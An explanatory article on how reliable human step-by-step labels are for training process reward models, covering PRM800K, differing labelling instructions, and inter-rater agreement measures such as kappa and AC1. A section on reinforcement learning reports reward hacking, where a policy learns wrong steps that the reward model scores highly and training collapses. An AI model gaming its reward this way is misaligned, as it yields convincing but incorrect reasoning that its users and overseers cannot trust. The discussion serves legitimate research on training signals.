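# How reliable are human labels of individual reasoning steps as training signals?

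## Step labels and the reward models trained on them

Large language models solve mathematics problems by writing a series of short steps that ends in an answer. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model that estimates how likely each step is to be correct. Developers use these estimates to choose among several solutions to the same problem, or as the reward when they train the first model further.

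A process reward model (PRM) learns what a correct step looks like from examples. People made the first large sets of examples by reading model-written solutions and giving each step a step label, which records their judgement of it. Papers on PRMs mostly treat these human labels as the truth. The labels' reliability depends on how consistent the labellers were and how often they were right.

PRM800K is the best-known collection of step labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions at OpenAI. They dropped quality-control items and labels from tasks that labellers could not finish, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training. PRM800K is the most widely used dataset of its kind, according to *ScalePRM* (2025), a paper on machine-made labels.

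### From a worked solution to a training target

Lightman and colleagues print a solution in which a version of GPT-4 makes a small mistake. The problem was to find the mean test score of 30 students, of whom 20 scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. The correct answer is 84, but the model got 83.33. Its solution, shortened here to five steps, went wrong in the third step.

| Step | What the model wrote, in short | Outcome label | Step label, stopping at the first error | Step label meaning "correct so far" |
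|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add up the scores and divide by the number of students | wrong | correct | correct |
| 2 | The total is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2 | wrong | correct | correct |
| 3 | That equals 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100 | wrong | incorrect | incorrect |
| 4 | That equals 2,500 | wrong | none | incorrect |
| 5 | 2,500 ÷ 30 = 83.33 | wrong | none | incorrect |

Step 3 replaces one score of 100 with 80, which makes the sum 20 points too low. The arithmetic in steps 4 and 5 is correct but uses that wrong sum.

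Lightman and colleagues trained their solver to put each step on its own line, so a solution is easy to split into steps at the line breaks. A labeller then rates each step in order as positive, negative or neutral. For most of the project, the labeller stopped at the first negative step, which gives the fourth column of the table.

The last column follows an earlier DeepMind project. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used first-error labelling, in which annotators marked only the first major mistake, if there was one. The researchers then labelled every step before the mistake "correct" and every step from there on "incorrect". A step label in this dataset therefore covers everything up to and including that step, while a label in the other dataset covers only the step itself.

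One reason to stop labeling at the first error is that once a solution has gone wrong, it is no longer clear what it would mean for a later step to be correct, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. However, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that current reasoning models often go back and repair their own mistakes, and labels that end at the first mistake contain nothing about these repairs.

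Training fits the PRM's probabilities to the labels. Write $q_t$ for the probability that the PRM gives to step $t$ being correct, once it has read the problem and all steps up to $t$. If the first wrong step is number $j$, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\log(1-q_j) + \sum_{t<j} \log q_t$$

For the test-score solution, that is $\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \log(1-q_3)$. If the PRM currently gives 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, the three terms are −0.05, −0.11 and −0.36. The third has the most room for improvement, and training pushes $q_3$ towards zero. The label is the only information in the formula about whether a step is right, so if the labeller had overlooked the missing 20 points and passed step 3, the third term would be $\log q_3$, which is −1.20. Training would then push $q_3$ towards one, more strongly than the correct label pushes it towards zero.

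### Outcome and process supervision

A cheaper alternative is outcome supervision, which trains a reward model only on whether the final answer is right. A script compares 83.33 with 84 and marks every step "wrong", as in the third column of the table, so no person needs to read the solution. But the reward model must then infer where the error occurred, and a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets a good label. Process supervision, which means training on step labels, avoids both problems if the labels are right.

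Uesato and colleagues compared a reward model trained on outcomes with one trained on step labels (a PRM) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When the models picked among sampled solutions, 14.8% of the final answers were wrong with the outcome-trained model and 14.1% with the PRM. Trace error, the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step, was 4.4% and 3.5% respectively. The trace error figures depend heavily on how disagreements between human raters are counted. For the outcome-trained model, trace error is 0.6% if an error counts only when both raters see it and 8.3% if one rater is enough. For the PRM, the range is 0.5% to 6.5%. Both ranges are several times wider than the 0.9-point difference between the methods.

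Lightman and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for PRMs on harder problems and with far more labels than the 9,856 in the DeepMind training set. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, their PRM picked a right answer from 100 attempts per question 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. They attribute the difference from the DeepMind result to the amount of supervision, which seems plausible.

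"Let's Verify Step by Step" compares two large reward models trained on different sets of solutions, so the comparison is not controlled, as the paper acknowledges. In a separate controlled experiment, the large process reward model (PRM) labelled solutions for training smaller models. Process supervision again outperformed outcome supervision, but the step labels came from a single model applying a fixed threshold, without the fatigue or disagreement that affects human labellers. The experiment therefore leaves open how much of the benefit survives human inconsistency.

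### Choosing the best solution, and rewarding steps

A PRM has two main uses. The first is best-of-N selection, in which the solver writes N solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them all, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. This requires a single score per solution, which is commonly either the product of the step scores or the lowest step score. The product, $q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_T$, is the probability that every step is correct, if the PRM's scores are accurate probabilities.

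The product and the minimum of the step scores can rank solutions differently. Suppose one solution has twelve steps that each score 0.95, and another has four steps, three scoring 0.99 and one scoring 0.60. The products are 0.54 and 0.58, so the product ranks the short solution higher despite its weak step. The minimum ranks the long one higher, 0.95 to 0.60. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge the product's slight bias against longer solutions, but it made little difference in their tests. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum when neutral steps counted as correct. When neutral steps counted as incorrect, it solved 77.4% with the product and 77.8% with the minimum. Gadetsky and colleagues use only the last step's score, which they found marginally better than the product. Under the product or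 the minimum, one badly misjudged step is enough to give a good solution a low score.

The other use is reinforcement learning. The solver (the "policy") writes solutions, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-reward behaviour more common. An outcome reward is one number per solution, while a PRM supplies one per step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple step reward, $r_t = \log q_t$. The sum of these rewards over a solution is the logarithm of its product score, so the solutions with the highest total reward are the same ones that best-of-N would pick by product.

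Reinforcement learning tests a PRM much more severely than best-of-N selection does. Best-of-N uses the PRM to choose among existing solutions, while reinforcement learning trains a model to produce new ones that the PRM scores highly. If the PRM gives high scores to some kind of wrong step, training will tend to make that kind of step more common. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained one PRM on PRM800K with its human labels and another on the same solutions without labels, using a language model's own probabilities instead. The two PRMs performed almost equally in best-of-8 selection, at 60.0% and 60.1%. But when each PRM was the only source of reward for training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training collapsed in under 50 iterations with the human-labelled PRM and ran to the end with the label-free one. The collapse occurred even though the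 reward scheme, which credits a solution with roughly its lowest step score, is partly meant to delay reward hacking.

An investigation of the difference did not fully identify its source, so it is too early to blame label errors for the collapse. Still, the result means that a good best-of-N score is weak evidence that a set of labels is safe to optimise against. Gan and colleagues report a similar but milder result. They used PRM rewards only on problems where every sampled solution had failed. With a PRM trained on human step labels alone, the policy averaged 59.0% over six benchmarks, compared with 59.2% before training and 63.0% with ordinary outcome rewards.

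### Agreement and truth

Reliability and validity are different aspects of label quality. Reliability is the extent to which other qualified labellers, or the same ones on another day, would give the same labels. Validity is the extent to which the labels capture what they are meant to, which here is whether a step is correct.

Another problem from Lightman and colleagues shows that a wrong step can sound right. Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one of each colour. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. What is the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents? The model correctly counts 5 × 6 = 30 ways for the process to go. It then reasons that Alice and Bob must have moved the same colour, and that since there are five colours, there are five ways to do this. Their PRM failed to catch the error. After Alice's move, Bob has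 two balls of the colour she moved and can return either one, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3, not 1/6.

If five labellers read this without an answer key and all accept the five ways, their agreement is perfect. Their reliability is also perfect if five more labellers would do the same, even though the label is wrong.

Disagreement between two labellers gives a lower bound on their average error rate. When they disagree about a step that has a definite right label, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on a share $d$ of such steps, their average error rate is at least $d/2$. *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on systems that search documents while they answer, reports that a language-model labeller matched the researchers' hand labels on 84% of steps in 50 solutions, and presents this as validation of the machine's labels. The 16% disagreement implies that the person and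 the machine had an average error rate of at least 8%. The agreement rate gives no useful upper bound, because both may be wrong on the same steps.

The kind of error labellers make matters because of that possibility. Random errors are individual slips, such as misreading a sign or losing concentration at the end of a shift. Shared errors occur when labellers make the same mistake because the step is persuasive or the instructions mislead them.

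Agreement between labellers can make the worse of two sets of labels look better. Suppose each of three labellers misses 10% of the wrong steps. If their misses are independent, any two of them agree on only 82% of the wrong steps, but a majority vote misses just 2.8% ($3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3$). If all three miss the same 10%, they agree on every wrong step, but the vote still misses 10%, and adding thirty more labellers with the same blind spot would not help.

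Shared errors are probably worse for training too. Slips fall on steps that have little in common, so a large dataset can average out much of their effect. A shared error follows a pattern in the text, such as a neat counting argument that omits a case, and a PRM can learn that pattern. A policy trained on the PRM's rewards can then learn to make the error more often. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns about this failure, in which a policy sounds correct while becoming less reliable.

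### Human labels as the yardstick

Humans now write only some of the step labels in use. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the other current sources: sampling continuations from a step, automated verification, signals derived from final answers, and the solver's own uncertainty. Errors in human labels still matter because researchers use human labels to judge these replacements.

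In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the human labels in PRM800K with Monte Carlo labels, which depend on how often sampled continuations reach the right answer. The two kinds of label matched on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the model that wrote the continuations. Xie, Xu and colleagues count every mismatch as an error in the Monte Carlo label. Most may well be, but the comparison alone can't show which of the two labels is wrong.

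ProcessBench is a benchmark in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution. It reports F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) list results for process reward models (PRMs) by the source of their labels. Of two PRMs with the same 7-billion-parameter base model, the one trained on the human labels in PRM800K averages 56.5 and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels averages 28.9, which is strong evidence in favour of human labels as training data. The paper's own model reaches 85.2 after training on only 3,200 solutions labelled by outcome alone. However, it has a newer base model and reasons in writing before it judges, so its higher score can't be used to assess the labels in PRM800K.

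A few wrong human labels in a benchmark hardly matter when the best process reward model scores 30. When the best model scores 85, some of the remaining gap to a perfect score may come from steps where the model is right and the human label is wrong.

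## What labellers were asked to judge

Two labellers may label the same step differently because one of them misread the mathematics, or because the instructions allow both labels, in which case neither has made a mistake. How much the instructions leave to the labeller's judgement varies a lot between projects.

After the DeepMind dataset and PRM800K, three projects wrote their own labelling instructions. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics label solutions to problems of up to Olympiad difficulty. *PSPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) collected labels on about 36,000 steps from short reasoning problems that involve numbers. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) covers tool-using agents, which are language models that search the web, run commands or serve customers through other software. It counts each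 message from the agent as a step.

| Project | Labels | What makes a step wrong | Labels after the first wrong step | Extra material for the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | correct, incorrect | False information, or a step that the solver must undo | All incorrect | Reference solution |
| Lightman and colleagues (PRM800K) | positive, neutral, negative | Incorrect, unreasonable, out of place or hard to check | None, for most of the data | Final answer |
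| Zheng and colleagues (ProcessBench) | position of the first error, or "no error" | Mathematical, logical or conceptual error, or a missing condition or justification | None | Reference solution and answer |
| Li and colleagues | 1, 0, −1 | Logical, computational or factual error, or irrelevance | Each step has its own label | Correct answer |
| Fan and colleagues (AgentProcessBench) | +1, 0, −1 | False, harmful, against policy, or repeats a failed action | −1 until the agent corrects the error or starts an independent subtask | Official solution, and labels from three language models |

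Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions so that labellers would not favour one route to the answer. Zheng and colleagues supplied them because even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves. In both projects, labellers could tell whether the final answer was correct. A wrong final answer means that some step is wrong, so labellers who couldn't find the error had a reason to pick the most suspicious step anyway. In the second and much larger phase of PRM800K, 87% of the solutions had a wrong final answer.

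### What counts as a mistake

Uesato and colleagues asked labellers to find the first "major mistake", defined as a step where "the information expressed is incorrect", or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The second half of the definition catches steps that state nothing false, such as a decision to compute the wrong quantity. The first half sets no threshold for severity, so it can cover errors that few people would call major. In one of their examples, Carl buys 60 cookies at $0.10 each, and the model enters the price in its calculator as 0.1000000000000002. It correctly gets $6 for the cookies and $4 in change, but an annotator still marked the price step as the first mistake, presumably because of the stray digits.

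Lightman and colleagues describe PRM800K's neutral label in two ways. In the main text, neutral "indicates ambiguity" and applies to steps that are subtly misleading, or that are technically valid but poor suggestions. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to check. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress, and all other steps are negative.

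The two descriptions can give the same step different labels. A plain restatement of the problem is unambiguous, so it is positive under the first description, but it is neutral under the second. A subtly misleading step is neutral under the first and probably negative under the second, because it is hardly reasonable.

Labellers worked from separate instruction documents, which OpenAI released with the data. In the instructions for the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, the three ratings are called Great, Okay and Bad. A Great step is correct, quick to verify, appropriate and insightful. An Okay step is also correct but adds nothing of substance. The appendix is therefore the better guide to what labellers meant, and a neutral label in PRM800K mostly means that a step is correct but unhelpful, rather than possibly wrong.

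The Bad category is much wider than "incorrect". It covers false statements, gibberish, digressions, obvious dead ends, repetition, and true statements with too little explanation. OpenAI told labellers that a step should take about 30 seconds to verify, and that they should mark it Bad if they wanted pencil and paper. A labeller who marks a true but obscure step Bad has therefore followed the instructions, but the label is still wrong if a PRM learns from it that the step is incorrect. The OpenAI data format records a rating for each step but not the reason, so the ratings alone don't show how many Bad labels are of this kind.

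### One true step under five sets of instructions

The sample record that OpenAI prints to explain the data concerns the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, where 20! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. Suppose a solution to this problem contains the following line, with no working:

$$20! = 2^{18} \times 3^8 \times 5^4 \times 7^2 \times 11 \times 13 \times 17 \times 19$$

The line is true, and it is most of what the solver needs. Suppose another line remarks that 20! has 19 digits, which is also true but of no use. The definitions lead to these labels:

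| Instructions | The factorisation without working | "20! has 19 digits" |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | correct | correct |
| PRM800K, second phase | negative if the labeller needs pencil and paper, otherwise positive | neutral or negative |
| Zheng and colleagues | no error, or an error of missing justification | no error |
| Li and colleagues | positive | neutral or negative |
| Fan and colleagues | +1 | 0 |

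Neither line contains a mistake, yet each can get anything from the best label to the worst. Some of this variation is between projects, so it matters to anyone who merges their datasets. The cells with two labels are a problem even within a single project, because two careful labellers could choose different labels for the same line.

In PRM800K, the label on the factorisation depends on who reads it. Someone who knows how to count the factors of 2 in 20! can do it mentally (10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18) and will find the line easy to check, but someone rusty in number theory will not. OpenAI's instructions allow extra time for rustiness and leave the amount to the labeller's judgement. Some of what looks like rater severity (a labeller's stable tendency to give lower labels than others) may therefore be a lack of practice in one branch of mathematics.

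### Correct or useful

Three of the five schemes combine correctness and progress in a single scale, even though a step can be true but useless, or false but harmless.

Li and colleagues give 0 to a step that is correct but does not help to reach the conclusion, and −1 to a step that is "irrelevant to the given context and question". A true but irrelevant step fits both descriptions, so the remark about 19 digits has two possible labels in their row. A labeller has to decide how irrelevant such a step must be before it counts as an error.

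Progress is also a matter of degree. OpenAI's instructions include an example in which the solver looks for the last digit of 2 to the power 10,000 by listing small powers (2 ends in 2, 4 ends in 4, 8 ends in 8, and so on). The early lines are Great because they help the solver find the pattern, but later lines are only Okay because the solver is stalling. OpenAI accepted any switching point between the 6th power and the 10th. Two labellers can therefore follow the instructions, agree that every line is correct, and still disagree on four of the first ten lines if one switches at the 6th power and the other at the 10th.

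OpenAI's sample record has a similar case. The solution begins by restating the problem, and the labeller rated that step 0, with a note explaining that it is not incorrect but makes no progress. The second step proposes factoring both numbers into primes and looking for the common factors. This method solves the problem, but the labeller also rated the step 0. Under the instructions, a step that sets a direction can be Great, so a positive label would have been at least as easy to defend. OpenAI told labellers that they need not be fully systematic about such borderline cases. That was reasonable advice for labelling 75,000 solutions, but it means some of the disagreement between neutral and positive labels was by design.

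Progress is also hard to judge because it often shows only later. Fan and colleagues found that language models acting as labellers had the most trouble with neutral steps. Their explanation is that the value of such a step may depend on whether the agent later uses what it found. A person who reads the whole record can see whether it did, but a PRM that scores each step as it occurs can't, so it may be trained to predict something that the text it has seen so far doesn't determine.

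Under the prompt for these models, though not necessarily under the guidelines for human annotators, a false statement may get 0 if nothing later relies on it, even though the definition of −1 includes factual errors. Separate labels for whether a step is true and whether it helps would remove this overlap, but would require a second judgement on every step.

### How much explanation a step needs

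Zheng and colleagues count missing conditions, constraints and "necessary justifications" as errors if the omission affects the validity of the solution. Nobody can write a complete list of necessary justifications. The team told annotators to use their own expertise to identify errors beyond the listed types, which is sensible with doctoral-level annotators but leaves each of them to decide what counts as an error.

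The threshold may affect one of Zheng and colleagues' main results. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share in which annotators found an error rises from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 18.8% on the MATH competition set, and to 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of Olympiad-level problems. They conclude that models make more reasoning errors on harder problems even when they get the answer right. This is very likely true, but Olympiad problems often call for proofs or for arguments that cover every case, so an expert will also expect more justification. The annotators did not record the type of each error, so it is impossible to tell from the published labels how many of the errors behind the 51.8% figure are false statements and how many are gaps.

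An omission also has no obvious location. OpenAI's instructions include a short solution of $x^2 + x = 0$ that rewrites the equation as $x(x+1) = 0$, notes that if $x$ is not 0 one can divide by $x$ to get $x + 1 = 0$, and answers $x = -1$. It misses the other root, $x = 0$. OpenAI rates the division step Great or perhaps Okay, because it states nothing false, and the answer Bad, because it leaves out a case. An annotator looking for the first completeness error could just as well choose the division step, where the solver stopped considering $x = 0$. That annotator and OpenAI would agree on what is wrong with the solution, but first-error labelling would count them as disagreeing.

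### Steps that follow an error

The solution in OpenAI's sample record has 16 steps, and its only original error is in step 3, which factorises 200,000 as $2^9 \times 5^4$ instead of $2^6 \times 5^5$. Steps 4 to 13 work out the prime factors of 20! without using step 3, and they are all correct. Step 14 correctly explains how to combine two factorisations. Steps 15 and 16 then use the wrong powers from step 3 and arrive at 320,000 instead of 40,000.

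The labeller gave this solution three labels (0, 0 and −1) and stopped. Under the DeepMind rule, a label covers everything up to and including the step, so the solution would have two correct steps and 14 incorrect ones. Eleven of those 14 contain no false statements and do not depend on the error.

Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first error partly to simplify their comparison of outcome and process supervision. Both methods then give the same information about a correct solution, and process supervision adds only the location of the first error in a flawed one. Stopping there also limits the labellers' work, because finding the first mistake takes about as much effort as judging the whole solution without an answer key. Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error because the correctness of later steps is debatable.

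When labelling stops at the first error, everything after it is lost. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 test cases in PRM800K that could show whether a model can find an error in a complete solution, all from the small first phase. In the second phase, every solution in the test set ends at its first error.

PRM800K's broad Bad category makes this loss worse. Suppose step 4 of a ten-step solution is true but poorly explained, and step 8 contains an arithmetic error. A strict labeller marks step 4 negative and stops, while a lenient one passes step 4 and marks step 8 negative. They disagree only about step 4, but the strict labeller's only negative example is a true statement, and the arithmetic error is left unlabelled.

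First-error labelling is also hard to combine with a neutral category. In the annotation tool Potato, the neutral button works only when labellers rate each step independently, according to its documentation, *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*. First-error mode disables the button because the labeller's one click divides the solution into correct and incorrect parts. PRM800K's labellers rated every step up to the first negative one, which allowed neutral ratings but took more judgements per solution.

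AgentProcessBench continues labelling past the first error. Under its error-propagation rule, every later step that depends on the mistake, or is causally related to it, also gets −1 until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves to a subtask that does not depend on it. The rule handles repairs, which labels that stop at the first error cannot do, and it avoids giving credit to neat work based on a false premise. But labellers must then judge what a step depends on instead of whether it is correct. In the 16-step solution, the rule marks three steps incorrect if factoring 20! counts as an independent subtask and as many as 14 if it does not.

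The rule also affects comparisons between agents. Of the five models Fan and colleagues tested, one small model had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on hard tasks, which left fewer steps to be labelled −1. To deal with this, Fan and colleagues added a measure based only on the position of the first error.

Some evidence on whether the rule helps comes from language models acting as labellers. Fan and colleagues had three models judge eight attempts at each question from GAIA, a test of research with web tools, and used the judgements to choose one attempt. Removing error propagation raised accuracy from 49.1% to 52.8% with one judge, but lowered it from 64.2% to 50.9% with another and from 58.5% to 52.8% with the third. These scores are consistent with a test of 53 questions, which would mean the first judge gained two questions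 and the others lost seven and three. The loss of seven is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment measured how well models select answers, and people might not apply the rule more consistently than a simpler one.

### Where one step ends

A labeller can only judge the steps as someone has divided them. In the sample solution, step 3 is a single line, $200{,}000 = 2^5 \times 10^4 = 2^9 \times 5^4$. The first equality is false and the second is true. The line is one wrong step if kept whole, but splitting it at the second equals sign gives a wrong step followed by a valid deduction from it. That deduction raises the same questions as any other step that follows an error.

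Longer steps are also wrong more often because they have more lines that could contain an error. If each line has a 3% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, a one-line step is wrong 3% of the time and a five-line step about 14% of the time ($1 - 0.97^5$). The share of steps labelled incorrect therefore depends partly on how solutions are divided into steps. Agreement on the position of an error also depends on this division, because two labellers who point to neighbouring lines agree if both lines belong to the same step and disagree otherwise.

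Most projects split solutions at line breaks, which occasionally produces odd results. Uesato and colleagues print a solution in which an annotator marked a blank line before the final answer as the first mistake, though the researchers themselves would have accepted the solution. It was one of only five chosen at random from solutions with a correct answer and a rejected step.

This problem was harder for Zheng and colleagues because their solutions came from twelve models that divided text differently. Some produced many short fragments, and others packed several deductions into one long paragraph. To make the divisions more consistent, Zheng and colleagues removed all line breaks and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones at logical boundaries without changing the content.

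This gives annotators more uniform units, but a language model, rather than the solver, now sets the step boundaries. The model also changed the wording of some solutions, though fewer than 0.5%. Zheng and colleagues removed the solutions whose final answer changed, but this would not catch an altered intermediate step that left the answer the same. A PRM used on raw output will have to score the kinds of fragments and long paragraphs that the benchmark has made more uniform, so its accuracy there may differ from its benchmark score.

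### When a project changed its wording

Direct evidence that instructions affect agreement comes from a related task. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired experts to judge whether whole responses from models that read both images and text were correct, with three annotators per response. In early pilots, some annotators objected to details they could not determine from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

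The revised instructions told annotators to focus on major errors and defined these for images, reasoning and factual knowledge. They also told annotators to count major omissions, such as a logical gap in a mathematical solution. The share of responses on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75. A similar measure of agreement on which of two responses was better rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

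The first of these gains is easier to compare with other projects when expressed as agreement between pairs of labellers. When three people answer a yes-or-no question and are not unanimous, exactly one of the three pairs agrees. Average agreement between pairs therefore rose from 74% ($0.61 + 0.39/3$) to 83% ($0.75 + 0.25/3$), and disagreement fell by about a third.

The wording may not account for all of this. Yasunaga and colleagues revised their instructions over several pilots and did not run a controlled comparison, so practice or easier examples may have contributed. The judgements also covered whole responses. The effect on step labels could be smaller, because a single step contains less to object to, or larger, because labellers must also agree on where an error begins.

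Annotators who look only for major errors will agree more often partly because they no longer report minor ones, so the higher agreement may also have come with more errors going unreported. Ignoring minor errors suits a benchmark of whole responses, where they hardly matter. But in a chain of reasoning, a small error in one step can make the final answer wrong, as the missing 20 points did in the test-score problem.

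## How agreement between labellers is measured

Researchers measure agreement by having two or more people label the same steps independently and comparing their labels. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of steps on which the labels match. It can be high even when labellers rarely agree on which steps are wrong.

Suppose two labellers, Ann and Ben, judge the same 1,000 steps. Each flags 50 steps as incorrect, but they overlap on only 20.

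| | Ben flags | Ben passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Ann passes | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose Ann and Ben label the same 1,000 reasoning steps, and each flags 50 as wrong. They agree on 940 steps, or 94%, but Ben flags only 20 of the 50 steps that Ann flags, or 40%. Nearly all their agreement comes from the 920 steps that neither flagged. Two people who each flagged 5% of steps at random would agree on about 90% of all steps.

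### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the percentage agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller flagged as many steps as before but chose them at random. Ann and Ben would then both flag 0.25% of steps (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95), so $P_e$ is 0.905 and kappa is 0.035/0.095, or 0.37. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

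Now suppose that half of all steps are wrong, and that Ann and Ben each flag 500 steps, 470 of them the same. They still agree on 94% of steps, but they would agree on only 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.88.

On a widely used scale, 0.37 is "fair" and 0.88 is "almost perfect". Language researchers often want at least 0.8 and accept tentative conclusions from values as low as 0.67. These thresholds are conventions. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art".

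Cohen's kappa suits two labellers who judge the same steps in unordered categories. For ordered labels such as negative, neutral and positive, Cohen later added weighted kappa, in which disagreements between distant categories count for more:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{i\cdot}\,p_{\cdot j}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of steps that Ann puts in category $i$ and Ben puts in category $j$. Ann puts a share $p_{i\cdot}$ of all steps in category $i$, and Ben puts a share $p_{\cdot j}$ in category $j$. The weight of a disagreement between categories $i$ and $j$ is $w_{ij}$, which is zero when $i = j$.

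Suppose Ann and Ben each rate 10 of 100 steps negative, 20 neutral and 70 positive. They agree on 80 steps. One chooses negative and the other neutral on 4 steps, and one chooses neutral and the other positive on 16. Unweighted kappa is 0.57. It rises to 0.67 if a disagreement between neighbouring categories counts half as much as one between negative and positive, and to 0.77 if it counts a quarter as much.

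The weights can be chosen based on how the labels will be used. If training counts neutral steps as correct, disagreements between neutral and positive don't matter, so the useful comparison is between negative and the other two labels combined, which gives a kappa of 0.78. If training counts neutral steps as incorrect, the useful comparison is between positive and the other two, and kappa is 0.62. Equal spacing is hard to justify for PRM800K because its neutral steps are mostly correct but unhelpful, which puts them closer to positive than to negative.

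Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more labellers. If $n$ people label step $i$ and $n_{ik}$ of them choose category $k$, agreement on that step is the share of pairs of labellers who match:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik} - 1)$$

If two of three labellers flag a step, $P_i$ is 1/3. Averaging $P_i$ over all steps gives $P_o$. $P_e$ is $\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of all labels in category $k$. Different people can label different steps, which suits large projects. However, every step needs the same number of labels.

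Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these coefficients. It works with any number of labellers, gaps in the data and any measure of distance between labels:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two labels on the same step, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole pool. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch; for numbers, it is the squared difference. The choice of distance can change alpha a lot. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through one set of ratings for which alpha is 0.743 if the ratings are treated as unordered names, 0.815 if treated as ranks and 0.849 if treated as numbers.

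With two unordered categories, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly equal. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that they differ by $(1-\kappa_F)/(NR)$, where $\kappa_F$ is Fleiss' kappa, $N$ is the number of steps and $R$ is the number of labellers. The difference is 0.0003 for Ann and Ben's 1,000 steps, so reporting both coefficients adds almost no evidence beyond reporting one.

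### The dispute over rare categories

Agreement can be high while kappa is low, a pattern that statisticians call the kappa paradox and that turns up regularly in AI research. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for a rating on which two people agreed exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. These figures would follow if there were 14 items and one person gave an uncommon score to two of them while the other gave it to a different one. A slightly negative kappa would then fairly describe how well the two people agreed on the uncommon score, though 14 items would be far too few to support any conclusion.

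The statistician Kilem Gwet thinks kappa itself is flawed. Its chance term uses all the labels, as if labellers had assigned every one at random, an assumption Gwet considers unacceptable. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposed a more stable coefficient, AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which for two categories is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average share of steps flagged. This term shrinks as the labels concentrate in one category, while kappa's grows. AC1 is 0.93 for Ann and Ben's original labels and 0.88 when half the steps are wrong. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), a paper on agreement in clinical research, recommends AC1 in all cases.

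Artstein and Poesio defend kappa's sensitivity to rare categories. If nearly all steps are correct, a labeller who passes every step will usually be right and agree with most colleagues, so high agreement doesn't show that labellers can tell wrong steps from correct ones. Suppose Ann and Ben each flag 50 of 1,000 steps. Ben flags 40% of the steps that Ann flags (20 of 50) and 3% of the steps that she passes (30 of 950). Because they flag equally often, Artstein and Poesio's formula for kappa reduces to the difference between these two shares, which is 0.37.

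AC1 can even rise when a labeller stops reading the steps. If Ben passes all 1,000 without reading them while Ann still flags 50, their agreement rises from 94% to 95% and AC1 from 0.93 to 0.95, but kappa falls to zero. Something similar happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, where kappa was 0.000 on some sets of items because one annotator gave every item the same label. The paper attributes the low kappas to the paradox and treats the high AC1 values as evidence of strong reliability. The annotator may well have been right about every item, but identical labels are no evidence of an ability to tell items apart.

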